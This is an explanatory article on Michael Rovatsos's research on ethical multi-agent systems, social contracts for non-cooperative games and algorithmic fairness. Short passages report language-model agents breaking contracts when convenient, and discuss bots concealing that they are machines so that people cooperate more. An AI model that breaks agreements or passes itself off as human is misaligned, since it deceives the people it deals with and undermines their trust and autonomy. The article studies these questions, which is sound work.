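# Michael Rovatsos on ethical multi-agent systems and responsible autonomous decisions

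## Rovatsos's career and his approach to ethical AI

Michael Rovatsos is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. He works on multi-agent systems, in which many people or programs make independent decisions that affect one another. His early research was on how software agents communicate, plan and learn together. Since about 2014 he has concentrated on the ethics of such systems, particularly how to build fairness, transparency and accountability into their algorithms.

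### Career and posts

Rovatsos comes from Greece, spent most of his early years in Germany, and started in AI in 1999 with an undergraduate thesis at the University of Saarbrücken. After a year as a software engineer at an AI startup in Frankfurt, he began a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich and completed it in 2004. He joined Edinburgh as a lecturer that year and has stayed there. His university profile, *Professor Michael Rovatsos*, lists his promotions to Senior Lecturer in 2013, Reader in 2017 and Professor in 2019.

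From January 2018 to July 2023 he directed the Bayes Centre, the university's innovation hub for data science and AI. He also coordinated the university's AI strategy from 2020 to 2022, and led its adoption of AI in research, teaching and operations from 2023 to 2025. As of April 2026 he is Dean of Research and Innovation for the College of Science and Engineering, and the university's academic liaison at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He sits on the board of The Data Lab, Scotland's innovation centre for data science and AI. In June 2025 he became an expert adviser to the Scottish Technology Council, a new body that advises Scottish ministers (University of Edinburgh, 2025). He writes about the harms of AI, but his job has also been to get organisations to use it, which may partly explain why his ethics is so practical.

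### Agents, payoffs and a dilemma

In this field, an agent is a person or program that chooses actions in pursuit of its own objectives, and a multi-agent system is one in which several agents interact. In *Michael Rovatsos*, an account of his work from his Bayes Centre years, Rovatsos gives as examples the bots that investment companies use for trading, the bots that bid for advertising space next to search results, and the human drivers on ridesharing and food delivery platforms. Nobody can control all of these agents centrally, but a designer can set the rules and incentives under which they interact.

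Rovatsos uses the everyday example of drivers choosing routes. Suppose 100 drivers want to get from one side of a city to the other. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The direct road takes 0.6 minutes for every driver on it, so 30 minutes with 50 drivers and 60 minutes with all 100. Drivers have a reason to switch to the direct road as long as it is faster, so they end up all on it, and everyone needs an hour. If half of them took the ring road instead, those 50 would still need 60 minutes, but the other 50 would need only 30, and the average would fall to 45. Nobody would be worse off, but the drivers won't settle on this split by themselves, because anyone on the ring road can save almost half an hour by switching to the direct road.

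A navigation app could bring about the better split by recommending the ring road to half its users. In *Building Ethical AI Solutions*, the slides for a talk to the Scottish technology sector, Rovatsos (2021) asked, among other design questions, "Is the platform allowed to propose individually sub-optimal routes?" He also asked whether two people in identical situations may get different recommendations, whether all users should count equally in the overall welfare, and whether paying customers may get preferential treatment. In the example, the app has to treat identical drivers differently on any given day to save any time. It could rotate them so that everybody averages 45 minutes over the month. That is arguably fair, though each driver has to trust that their turn on the fast road will come.

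The Prisoner's Dilemma, from game theory, is a smaller model of the same conflict, in which two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets more by defecting whatever B does, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for B. So both defect, and each gets 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It also has the lowest social welfare in the table, where social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. The total is 2, compared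 with 5 when only one player defects and 6 when both cooperate.

Social welfare is one moral objective, a rule that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the group. Another such rule ranks outcomes by the payoff of the worst-off member. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation comes first under both rules. The worst-off player gets 1 when both defect and 0 when only one does, so mutual defection ranks above one-sided defection under the second rule, but below it under social welfare. The rules also give different results for the drivers. When half of them move to the ring road, total travel time falls by a quarter, but the slowest driver still takes an hour, so the change is an improvement under the first rule but not the second. Choosing between the rules is a moral decision, and a programmer who writes "minimise total travel time" has made it, perhaps without noticing.

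One way out of the dilemma is to repeat the game. A player who defects today can then lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, so cooperation can become stable. Rovatsos began with this approach in his first listed paper, *Learning Cooperation in Repeated Games*, written with J. Lind in 1999. Another way out is to change the payoffs. A fine of 3 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. But it is difficult to get self-interested players to accept the fine, which Rovatsos compares to asking taxpayers to design their own tax system. He and Alan Davoust later addressed this problem with a theorem about social contracts.

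### From agent communication to ethical AI

Before 2014, the agents Rovatsos studied were mostly programs. His doctoral thesis, *Computational Interaction Frames*, and a run of later papers dealt with communication between agents in open systems, where programs by different makers meet and nobody can guarantee that they use messages in the same way. He also worked on planning, and in 2011 he and A. Jonsson published a best-response method. In game theory, a best response is the choice that serves one agent best while the others' choices stay fixed. If each agent's plan is a best response to all the others, the plans form a Nash equilibrium. With his doctoral student George Christelis, he worked on automated norm synthesis, in which a program works out the rules of conduct for a group of agents so that a human designer need not write them by hand. His CV also lists papers from 2012 and 2015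 that apply multi-agent planning to shared travel, with passengers as the agents.

Rovatsos worked on two European projects during this change. SmartSociety ran from January 2013 to December 2016 with about €6.8 million in funding. He led its work on "social orchestration", software that coordinates the collective activity of people on online platforms. He also coordinated ESSENCE, a training network for young researchers that ran from November 2013 to October 2017 and dealt with technologies to align meaning among humans and machines. ESSENCE seems to extend the older research on communication to include people. SmartSociety raised newer problems, because software that matches travellers to rides or workers to jobs also determines who gets the good ones. In August 2015, Rovatsos was already on a panel about privacy and ethics in the project.

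Rovatsos's profile dates his turn to ethical AI to "around 2014", while his speaker biography in *Ethics of AI* (2021), the notice for a tutorial he gave at the UK's Safe and Trusted AI doctoral training centre, gives 2015. The titles of his talks suggest a gradual change, from "Mechanism Design in the Wild" and "Algorithms for the Sharing Economy" in 2015 to "Making Smart Societies Fair" and "Algorithmic Fairness" in 2017. He says that multi-agent systems had become part of daily life through the gig economy, transport and social media, and that this led him to the ethical problems they cause there. He later worked on UnBias, a project on algorithmic fairness, and then on ReEnTrust and Making Systems Answer, which were about how platforms and autonomous systems should respond to the people they affect.

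### Turning values into constraints

In his university profile, Rovatsos says that aligning AI with human values in a multi-agent setting mostly means creating mechanisms to elicit the views of users and stakeholders, and then to "translate them into concrete constraints and optimisation criteria for algorithms", as well as into design principles.

An optimisation criterion is the quantity that an algorithm tries to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. Suppose the developers of the navigation app interview its users and learn that they want less time lost in traffic overall, but would feel cheated if the app sent them down a road that took over 15 minutes longer than the other. The criterion is then total travel time, which the algorithm minimises, and the constraint is that travel times on the two roads may differ by at most 15 minutes.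 The 50–50 split violates this constraint because the difference is 30 minutes. The best split that satisfies it has 75 drivers on the direct road, at 45 minutes each, and 25 on the ring road, at 60 minutes each. The average is 48.75 minutes, which is 3.75 minutes more than without the constraint but still over 11 minutes less than when the drivers choose for themselves.

This approach is attractive because it shows what people give up to uphold a value. Users who learn that their 15-minute limit makes everyone lose just under four minutes on average can decide whether they still want it. The interviews are the weak point, because people's stated views depend on what they understand of the system, and they may not know what they would accept until it happens to them. Rovatsos seems well aware of this. He writes that his work with users means stepping away from simple mathematical models to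 look at how people perceive these platforms and what strategies they use on them, and that it takes a good deal of public education about how the systems work.

### "Ethical AI" and "AI ethics"

In October 2018 Rovatsos gave a talk in Nicosia called "Towards Ethical AI (no more AI ethics, please)". He repeated the contrast in two 2019 talks, "From AI ethics to ethical AI" at the Alan Turing Institute in March and "Toward Ethical AI (not more AI ethics)" in Münster in May. He writes in his profile that much of the debate about the ethical risks of AI "can be rather speculative", and that he is interested in the concrete computational mechanisms inside AI-driven systems. In his contrast, AI ethics is discussion of what AI might do to society and which principles should govern it, while ethical AI is the engineering of systems that behave acceptably.

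Within months of asking for no more AI ethics, Rovatsos taught tutorials called "AI Ethics" at two international events in the summer of 2019, so his slogan was not a rejection of the whole subject. His 2021 tutorial covered philosophical and societal questions as well as technical methods, and its abstract describes the debate as moving from speculation about humanity's future towards problems that businesses and governments face when they adopt AI. This is a reasonable priority because an engineer can test a ride-matching algorithm today, but it doesn't show that the more speculative risks are small. The word "speculative" also covers risks as different as harms with no known mechanism and harms that just haven't happened yet.

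Engineers can set philosophy aside only up to a point. Stahl (2021), in *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI*, holds that any discussion of the ethics of AI needs a sound understanding of the concept of ethics, and he separates three purposes that AI can serve: efficiency and profit, social control, and human flourishing. The developers of the navigation app can elicit views and respect every constraint, and the app may still exist mainly to send drivers past certain shops. Rovatsos raises this issue in his own design questions when he asks whether the platform should take advertising revenue from locations into account. Developers can't answer that question with an optimisation method. They have to argue about what the app is for, which is the kind of AI ethics he was tired of.

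### Contested values

The obvious worry about the method is that people disagree about values and that some values are hard to quantify. Another researcher, in the abstract of a 2019 talk at the University of Oxford, *From social interaction to ethical AI*, complained that much of the debate was about dilemmas on which not even humans can agree. The researcher added that designers cannot vet a machine in the usual way if it keeps learning from people after its release. In Ipsos' *Debating Responsible AI* (2023), some UK experts warned against defining responsible AI too prescriptively, because priorities differ between societies and over time, and a rigid definition can miss what nobody has foreseen.

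Rovatsos has a decent reply to the problem of putting numbers on values. A constraint can forbid the app to store where people have been without anyone deciding how many minutes of travel time a unit of privacy is worth. Values that can't be expressed as constraints can enter as design principles. Constraints on outputs also help somewhat with systems that keep learning, since software can check each recommendation against the 15-minute limit whatever the model has learned. But this only works for values that someone has stated as a checkable condition. In his 2021 slides, Rovatsos mapped the values around AI and noted that some differ in kind: trust is valuable only for its effects, and whether the same is true of transparency is open to debate. These differences are a reason not to combine all the values in one weighted sum.

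Disagreement is a harder problem, though part of the reply is that the method is local. The developers of a navigation app need to know what its users and the people along its routes will accept, which is a smaller task than settling what fairness is. The Ipsos experts partly support this, since they also argued that agreement on responsible AI often has to come from the bottom up and in context. But local views can also conflict in ways that more interviews won't fix. For example, three equally large groups might have a stake in the app. Commuters rank speed first, clean air second and equal treatment third. Residents rank clean air first, then equal treatment, then speed. Delivery drivers rank equal treatment first, then speed, then clean air. Two of the three groups prefer speed to clean air, two prefer clean air to equal treatment, and two prefer equal treatment to speed. Even if the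 developers know everyone's views perfectly, majority voting gives them no objective to optimise. They need a further rule for combining the views, and people can disagree about that rule too.

In recent years Rovatsos has also endorsed another option, which is to let people deliberate so that their views may change before anyone counts them. In March 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public to discuss AI policy for a day. Rovatsos wrote the foreword to the resulting report, according to the university's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*, and described the decisions ahead as partly about "who gets a voice in shaping these technologies". The participants recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with members drawn at random to reflect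 the population. That is a serious answer to the question of whose values should count, but it is far too general to specify an algorithm. The participants' recommendations covered skills, infrastructure and health data, and the university's *Data and AI Exchange* acknowledges that some questions remained unresolved at the end of the day. Developers would again have to translate such results into a weight or a threshold in software, and this is the part of the method where they have the most discretion.

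## Social contracts between self-interested agents

A fine for defecting would resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but self-interested players would have to agree to it first. In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) set out to design fines and rewards that every player would accept. The intended players are software agents that pursue their owners' interests in everyday matters such as route-finding or energy management, and need moral guidelines that work without human intervention. In political philosophy, from which the paper takes the term, a social contract is a set of rules that people would commit to voluntarily because they would be worse off under anarchy.

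Each of the other ways to get agents to cooperate has a drawback. Programmers can build moral values into an agent, but this may put its owner at a disadvantage against less scrupulous rivals, so the programmer faces the dilemma instead of the agent. An authority such as a city can charge tolls, but many groups of agents have no such authority. An outside sponsor can offer rewards without fines, which the players would accept. But Davoust and Rovatsos cite an earlier result that this costs the sponsor nothing only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it isn't.

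### Three conditions for a contract

Let uᵢ(a) be the payoff of player i when the players take the joint action a, and let π(G) be what the players choose in the game G. A moral objective f gives every list of payoffs a score, and b is the joint action whose payoffs score highest. A social contract turns G into a game G′ with the same players and actions but different payoffs u′, and must meet three conditions.

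| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Effective deterrent | The players' choice in the new game scores as well as the best outcome of the old game | f(u′(π(G′))) = f(u(b)) |
| No deficit | In every outcome, the new payoffs add up to no more than the old ones | Σ u′ᵢ(a) ≤ Σ uᵢ(a) for every a |
| Individual rationality | Every player expects at least as much from the new game as from the old one | u′ᵢ(π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(π(G)) for every i |

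Davoust and Rovatsos proved that if the moral objective is social welfare, every game has such a contract. They assumed that all players know the rule they use to choose their strategies, and that this rule always gives the same result for the same game.

### Working out the payoffs

The proof constructs the contract from what each of the n players would earn without one and the joint action b that produces the largest total payoff. The surplus, σ, is the difference between the total from b and the total without a contract. If everyone plays their part in b, each player gets their payoff without a contract plus σ/n. The contract divides the total from any other joint action in the same proportions.

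σ = Σ uᵢ(b) − Σ uᵢ(π(G))

u′ᵢ(b) = uᵢ(π(G)) + σ/n

u′ᵢ(a) = u′ᵢ(b) × Σ uⱼ(a) / Σ uⱼ(b)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, both players defect by default and get 1 each. Mutual cooperation has the largest total payoff, 6, which is 4 more than the default total. The players split this surplus equally, so each gets 1 + 2 = 3. Since this gives each player half the total, they also split the total of every other outcome in half.

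| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a player who defects alone has to hand over half of the 5 to the other player. If B cooperates, A now gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore best for each player whatever the other does. Both end up with 3 instead of 1, and neither has to hand over the 2.5.

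The recipe gives every player a fixed share of the total, so nobody gains from an action that shrinks it. Davoust and Rovatsos conclude that playing one's part in b always becomes a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of every game. Suppose two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag, a hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If both hunt hare by default, the recipe leaves them with 5 each when both hunt stag, 3 each when both hunt hare, and 1.5 each when they split up. A hunter who expects the other to hunt hare still does better with hare, so both may keep hunting hare. With a larger penalty, such as making a lone hare hunter pay the stag hunter 4, hunting stag is best whatever the other does. The theorem therefore still holds, but its proof needs larger penalties than the recipe provides.

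Sharing the surplus equally doesn't make the players' payoffs equal. If they would earn 8 and 2 without a contract and the best total is 14, they get 10 and 4 with one, so the gap is still 6. Davoust and Rovatsos note that any other division of the surplus would also satisfy their conditions. In practice, they expect the players to bargain over the division, with their payoffs without a contract as the fallback.

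### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to fairness

Davoust and Rovatsos also considered other moral objectives, such as raising the payoff of the worst-off player or making payoffs equal. They proved that if an objective ever ranks an outcome with a smaller total payoff above one with a larger total, some games have no contract that meets all three conditions.

Their proof uses a game in which one player chooses the outcome. Suppose A can choose between an outcome that pays A 10 and B 1, and another that pays both of them 3. A will take the 10. The worst-off rule favours the equal outcome, so a contract has to raise the worst-off player to 3, but A won't sign unless A still gets 10. The contract would therefore need 13 in total, but the game pays at most 11.

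There would be enough money to pay B 3 if A accepted 8. But A has the right to refuse, which a government that taxes people doesn't have to respect. Voluntary contracts can share out the gains from cooperation, but they can't take anything from a player who already does well without it. This is a serious limitation because many complaints about fairness are about such players. A might sign a contract if it were offered before the players knew who would be A and who would be B. John Rawls, the philosopher behind the worst-off rule, imagined people choosing principles of justice in this way, but the players in this model know their positions from the start.

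A partial improvement is often still possible. Davoust and Rovatsos define a weak social contract as one that improves on the default, as measured by the moral objective, without reaching the best outcome. They prove that one exists whenever the default leaves a surplus and giving more to at least one player would improve the objective. Under the worst-off rule, for example, the surplus can go to whoever has least.

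The improvement may be tiny, though. Suppose A has a third option that pays A 10.1 and B 0.8, which A now takes by default. Their payoffs then total 10.9, and the best possible total is 11, so a contract adds only 0.1 to share. Even if B gets all of it, B's payoff rises only to 0.9, while the fairest outcome would have paid B 3. The contract closes less than 5% of that gap, and Davoust and Rovatsos proved that in other games the percentage can be arbitrarily close to zero. They still think, rightly, that a contract is almost always worth having.

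### Conditions in the real world

The model assumes that players can transfer payoffs to each other, as they can with money. In the previous section's example, where all drivers need an hour by default, a contract could require drivers on the direct road to pay the equivalent of 15 minutes, which those on the ring road would share. With 50 drivers on each road, the direct road takes 30 minutes plus a payment worth 15, and the ring road takes 60 minutes minus compensation worth 15. Both come to 45 minutes, so nobody gains by switching and everybody is better off by the equivalent of 15 minutes. But drivers can't give each other minutes, and the amount of money that makes up for 15 lost minutes differs from one driver to the next.

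The model also assumes that everyone's payoffs are public. If they were private, players would have a reason to lie. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A could convince B that A would get 2 without a contract instead of 1, the recipe would give A 3.5 and B only 2.5. The paper leaves private values for future work, though Davoust (2018) had also considered them two years earlier in the talk *Fair game*.

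A known decision rule matters most when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two agents could settle on payoffs of 6 and 2 or of 2 and 6. If each expects to get its way, each wants at least 6 from a contract, but the best total they can reach is 9, which isn't enough for both. Davoust and Rovatsos reply that software agents could show each other their programs during the negotiation. Cautious agents might also prefer the certainty of a contract, though risk-seeking agents would want a larger share of the surplus. Sharing programs is plausible for simple agents but less so for language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next and are hard to predict from their code.

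Everyone must also sign the contract, because a single refusal puts all the players back in the original game. This is manageable with two agents, but with 100 drivers, any one of them could hold out for a bigger share.

Finally, these contracts need enforcement. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that purely technical mechanisms could enforce short-lived agreements between software agents. Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, study similar payments and assume that a court enforces them, since nobody would otherwise hand over anything valuable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma contract, the payment of 2.5 is never made because it deters defection. Dubey and Sahi argue that players won't find a payment credible if they never see it, so they allow transfers only in outcomes that actually occur.

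This rules out full cooperation in the example. The only transfers left would be between two cooperators, who have 6 between them, and each could get 5 by defecting, so no transfer could keep both from defecting. If the players may transfer money only when A defects alone, Dubey and Sahi's formula gives a best total of about 5.33. B always cooperates, A cooperates a third of the time, and A pays B 2 whenever A defects. The objection seems stronger for human institutions than for software, because agents that can inspect the code that moves the money need a precedent less.

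### Agents that write their own contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in games with many steps. One agent proposes payments that depend on what happens in the game, and any other agent can veto them. The contract in their Prisoner's Dilemma example, which uses different numbers, is exactly the one Davoust and Rovatsos's recipe would produce.

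Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and everyone can observe the whole game, the agents achieve the highest possible total in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats an agent wouldn't carry out. But the agent proposing the contract can keep the entire surplus. In the example above, A could offer a contract under which both cooperate and B pays A 2 for signing. A would get 5 and B would get 1, which is no more than B gets without a contract. They acknowledge that this can be unfair, and that limiting the transfers may reduce the total. The guarantee can also fail if more than one agent may propose contracts.

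Requiring the other agents' consent also matters. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) analysed players who make binding offers of side payments before a game. They found that the outcome isn't always efficient, even if contracts cost nothing and everyone is fully informed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payments that each player commits to without the other's consent don't produce cooperation.

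Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all reached the best possible total. In a harder game called Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing unless a contract pays for it. Larger groups struggled to find good contracts with a standard learning method. The researchers therefore first trained the agents under random contracts, so that they could learn what each contract was worth, and then let them learn what to propose. With this method, the agents did at least as well as a central controller in almost all the complex games. However, the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only a number, such as the payment for each piece of rubbish.

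### Tests with language models

Language models can write contracts in full, and researchers tested this in several experiments in 2026. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0% is what players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate, the models averaged 7% without help. Repeating the game with the same partner raised this to 59%, and a mediator that could play on the models' behalf raised it to 70%. Contracts worked best, at 80%. Each model proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the game's payoffs then followed the winning one.

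This is good evidence that contracts can work without altruism, but the gains were uneven. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% and GPT-4o 45%. GPT-4o also sometimes recognised that one action was dominant and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which violates even the minimal rationality that Davoust and Rovatsos assume. Tewolde and colleagues also note that rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium, so agents may not sign even a good contract.

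In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) used a board game in which two language model agents often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they could break these promises. The researchers let them negotiate contracts enforced by either a program or another language model, and found that these could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

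Enforcement seems essential. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient and negotiated less well than a simple strategy of making concessions. In Davoust and Rovatsos's model, nobody can break a contract, because the payoffs themselves have changed, and nobody can renegotiate one either. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) dealt with the hold-up problem, in which one party invests first and the other can then demand better terms. A renegotiable contract had encouraged investment in an experiment with people, but it didn't protect investment between the two AI agents.

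### Cooperating with friendly machines

In all these models, players care only about their payoffs. People also seem to care whether they are dealing with a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 350 with another person and 348 with a bot. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

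People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time. But they cooperated less if they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Disclosure lowered cooperation with bots by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference. The experiment used one game and one algorithm and ran in the winter of 2017–18, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so the size of the effect may be different today.

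Distrust may not be the whole explanation. NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy* (2021) describes later experiments in which people cooperated less with AI even when it was cooperative, and took advantage of it more than of other people. If people defect because they expect to get away with it, reassuring them won't help much, but a contract might. Under the Prisoner's Dilemma contract above, exploiting a cooperative machine earns 2.5 and cooperating with it earns 3, so there would be less need to hide that it is a machine.

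In *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, a comment on the 2019 experiment, Rovatsos (2019) asked whether AI systems should ever be allowed to conceal their nature and lie to people for people's own benefit. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give an argument in favour. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that prejudice doesn't affect whom they hire, and people might likewise agree not to know whether they are dealing with a machine. They would have to agree to this as a general policy, because a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. But the researchers also say that blind auditions make hiring both fairer and more efficient, while a disguised bot may sacrifice people's dignity and autonomy for efficiency.

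The experts interviewed in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) also disagreed. Talal Rahwan, who led the study, said that a blanket policy may not be best for all objectives. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Mittelstadt has the better case, partly because a general policy of concealment could defeat itself. If everyone knew that any partner might be a bot posing as human, they would have reason to suspect humans too, and people in the experiment also cooperated less with humans they took for bots. Also, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits both players, a sales bot that passes as human may benefit only the seller.

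Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. It exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, but it does not exempt bots that would get better results by passing as human.

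## Fairness in algorithmic decisions about people

People usually can't negotiate with the software that helps decide whether they get a loan or a job interview. In early 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the UK government, commissioned a survey of research on bias in such decisions, and Rovatsos led the academics who wrote it. *Landscape Summary* (Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene, 2019) defined algorithmic bias as the unfair treatment of a group that can result from using an algorithm to support decisions. An algorithm has to distinguish between people to be useful for these decisions, since a lender wants to tell good payers from bad ones, so the question is whether it does so fairly.

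The report distinguishes procedural fairness from outcome fairness. Procedural fairness concerns the steps and inputs of a decision process, including who has a say in the rules and whether people can appeal. Outcome fairness concerns how the results are distributed across people and groups. The two can conflict. An employer may apply the same criteria to every applicant and still shortlist few members of some group, because a criterion such as education is a proxy for group membership.

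### Three definitions and a loan

Rovatsos and colleagues list three common definitions of fairness between groups. Anti-classification requires that a model use neither protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, nor proxies for them. Classification parity requires that groups receive equal proportions of positive outcomes, or equal proportions of errors. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group. For example, if a model gives some men and some women a 70% chance of repaying a loan, the same proportion of those men and women should repay.

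Anti-classification can hurt the people it should protect. Women reoffend less often than men, so a model that predicts reoffending without data on sex will overstate the risk from women. Anti-classification is also hard to verify. Even if a model excludes ethnicity, postcodes may act as a proxy for it, and an organisation without data on ethnicity can't easily check whether they do.

The other two definitions conflict with each other. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 50 would repay it, and in group B, 20 would. The lender approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, and 80% of the approved applicants in each group repay.

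| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved applicants who default | 10 | 4 |
| Share of good payers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of bad payers approved | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 20% |

An approval means the same in both groups and good payers have the same chance of getting one, but a bad payer in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If p is the share of a group that would repay, t the share of good payers approved and v the share of approved applicants who repay, then:

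share of bad payers approved = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the lender makes no bad loans or approves no good payers. The lender could raise group B's figure to 20% by approving 12 more bad payers, but then half of the group's 32 borrowers would default. Equal approval rates would be harder still, because to approve 50 people from group B, the lender would have to make at least 30 bad loans, even if it knew who would repay.

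A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US, had the same structure. Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that journalists found its false positive rate, the share of people flagged as high risk among those who didn't reoffend, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. But COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

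Rovatsos and colleagues conclude that no single approach to fairness works everywhere, because people interpret fairness differently and machines can't resolve disagreements that society hasn't resolved. Some choices are still better than others. When a lender turns down a good payer, that person loses a loan they could have afforded, and when it approves a bad payer, both sides may suffer. How much each error matters depends on the loan, so Rovatsos and colleagues want people to decide what is fair separately for each context.

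### Four sectors with little evidence

The report covers finance, local government, criminal justice and recruitment. Its case studies are lending models that exclude ethnic groups by proxy, predictions about child welfare, risk assessments of offenders, and software that sifts CVs. In *Algorithms*, a blog post about the report, Rovatsos (2019) showed how much the stakes vary by contrasting a prison sentence with a refusal to raise a credit card limit. He added that subtle bias can also matter, for example if software that sifts CVs slightly lowers the chances of millions of women.

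The report's main complaint is that few studies had measured algorithmic bias in action. It was not even clear how widely algorithms were used. One survey found that under 5% of English councils had AI projects, while researchers using freedom of information requests found at least 53 councils with predictive algorithms. Companies kept their models and data secret, and some machine learning models were hard for even their developers to understand.

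Even where researchers find a disparity, the algorithm may not be the cause. The report cites a US study in which African-American and Hispanic borrowers were considerably more likely to have expensive mortgages, even after the researchers controlled for credit scores and other risk factors. The researchers suggested that these borrowers shopped around less. The lack of a comparison with human decisions is just as important. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), to which the report contributed, found it far from clear whether algorithms carry more or less risk of bias than the people they replace.

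### Asking people which algorithm is fair

If fairness depends on context, developers could ask people what they consider fair in a particular case. Rovatsos and others tried this in UnBias, a project that the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh ran from 2016 to 2018. In *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people how a university should assign 34 coursework topics to 34 students. The students had rated each topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and participants could choose from five algorithms.

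A smaller example shows how the algorithms differ. Suppose three students can get allocation X, with ratings of 7, 7 and 3; allocation Y, with 6, 5 and 5; or allocation Z, with 3, 3 and 3. The criteria in the table come from an UnBias (2017) poster.

| Algorithm | Criterion | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smallest differences between students, with at least 70% of the highest possible total | Y |
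| A2 | Highest minimum rating, with at least 70% of the highest possible total | Y |
| A3 | Highest total | X |
| A4 | Highest minimum rating | Y |
| A5 | Smallest differences between students | Z |

A3, A4 and A5 use the total, worst-off and equal-payoff objectives, respectively, from the theory of social contracts. A5 picks the allocation that leaves everyone slightly unhappy because its only criterion is that payoffs are equal. A1 avoids this with a constraint of the kind Rovatsos wants developers to derive from people's values.

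The participants were 9 computer science undergraduates, 7 postgraduates and researchers in computer science, 10 people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and 13 professionals. They first saw only each algorithm's results, in graphs and tables, and named the algorithms they most and least preferred. After a group discussion, they read how each algorithm worked and chose again.

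A3 was the most popular algorithm in both rounds, with 27 choices in the first and 24 in the second, but the other algorithms together got almost half of the choices. Algorithms that combined two criteria gained support in the second round. Eight people's least preferred algorithm in the first round became their favourite in the second. Participants nearly always justified their choices in terms of fairness, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted everyone to be at least slightly happy, some accepted more inequality as long as nobody was very unhappy, and one objected that a student might not deserve a better topic. Context mattered too. One participant chose A3 essentially because getting a dull project "is not that big of a deal", and might have chosen differently if the stakes had been higher.

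The study is good evidence that well-informed people can disagree about fairness in a simple case and may later change their answers. It can't show what the public wants, because the sample was small and highly educated, the professionals were already interested in debates about algorithms, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Webb and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the explanations or the discussion changed people's minds. In early results from a larger follow-up, preferences clustered by nationality, so what a developer learns from people in one country may not apply in another.

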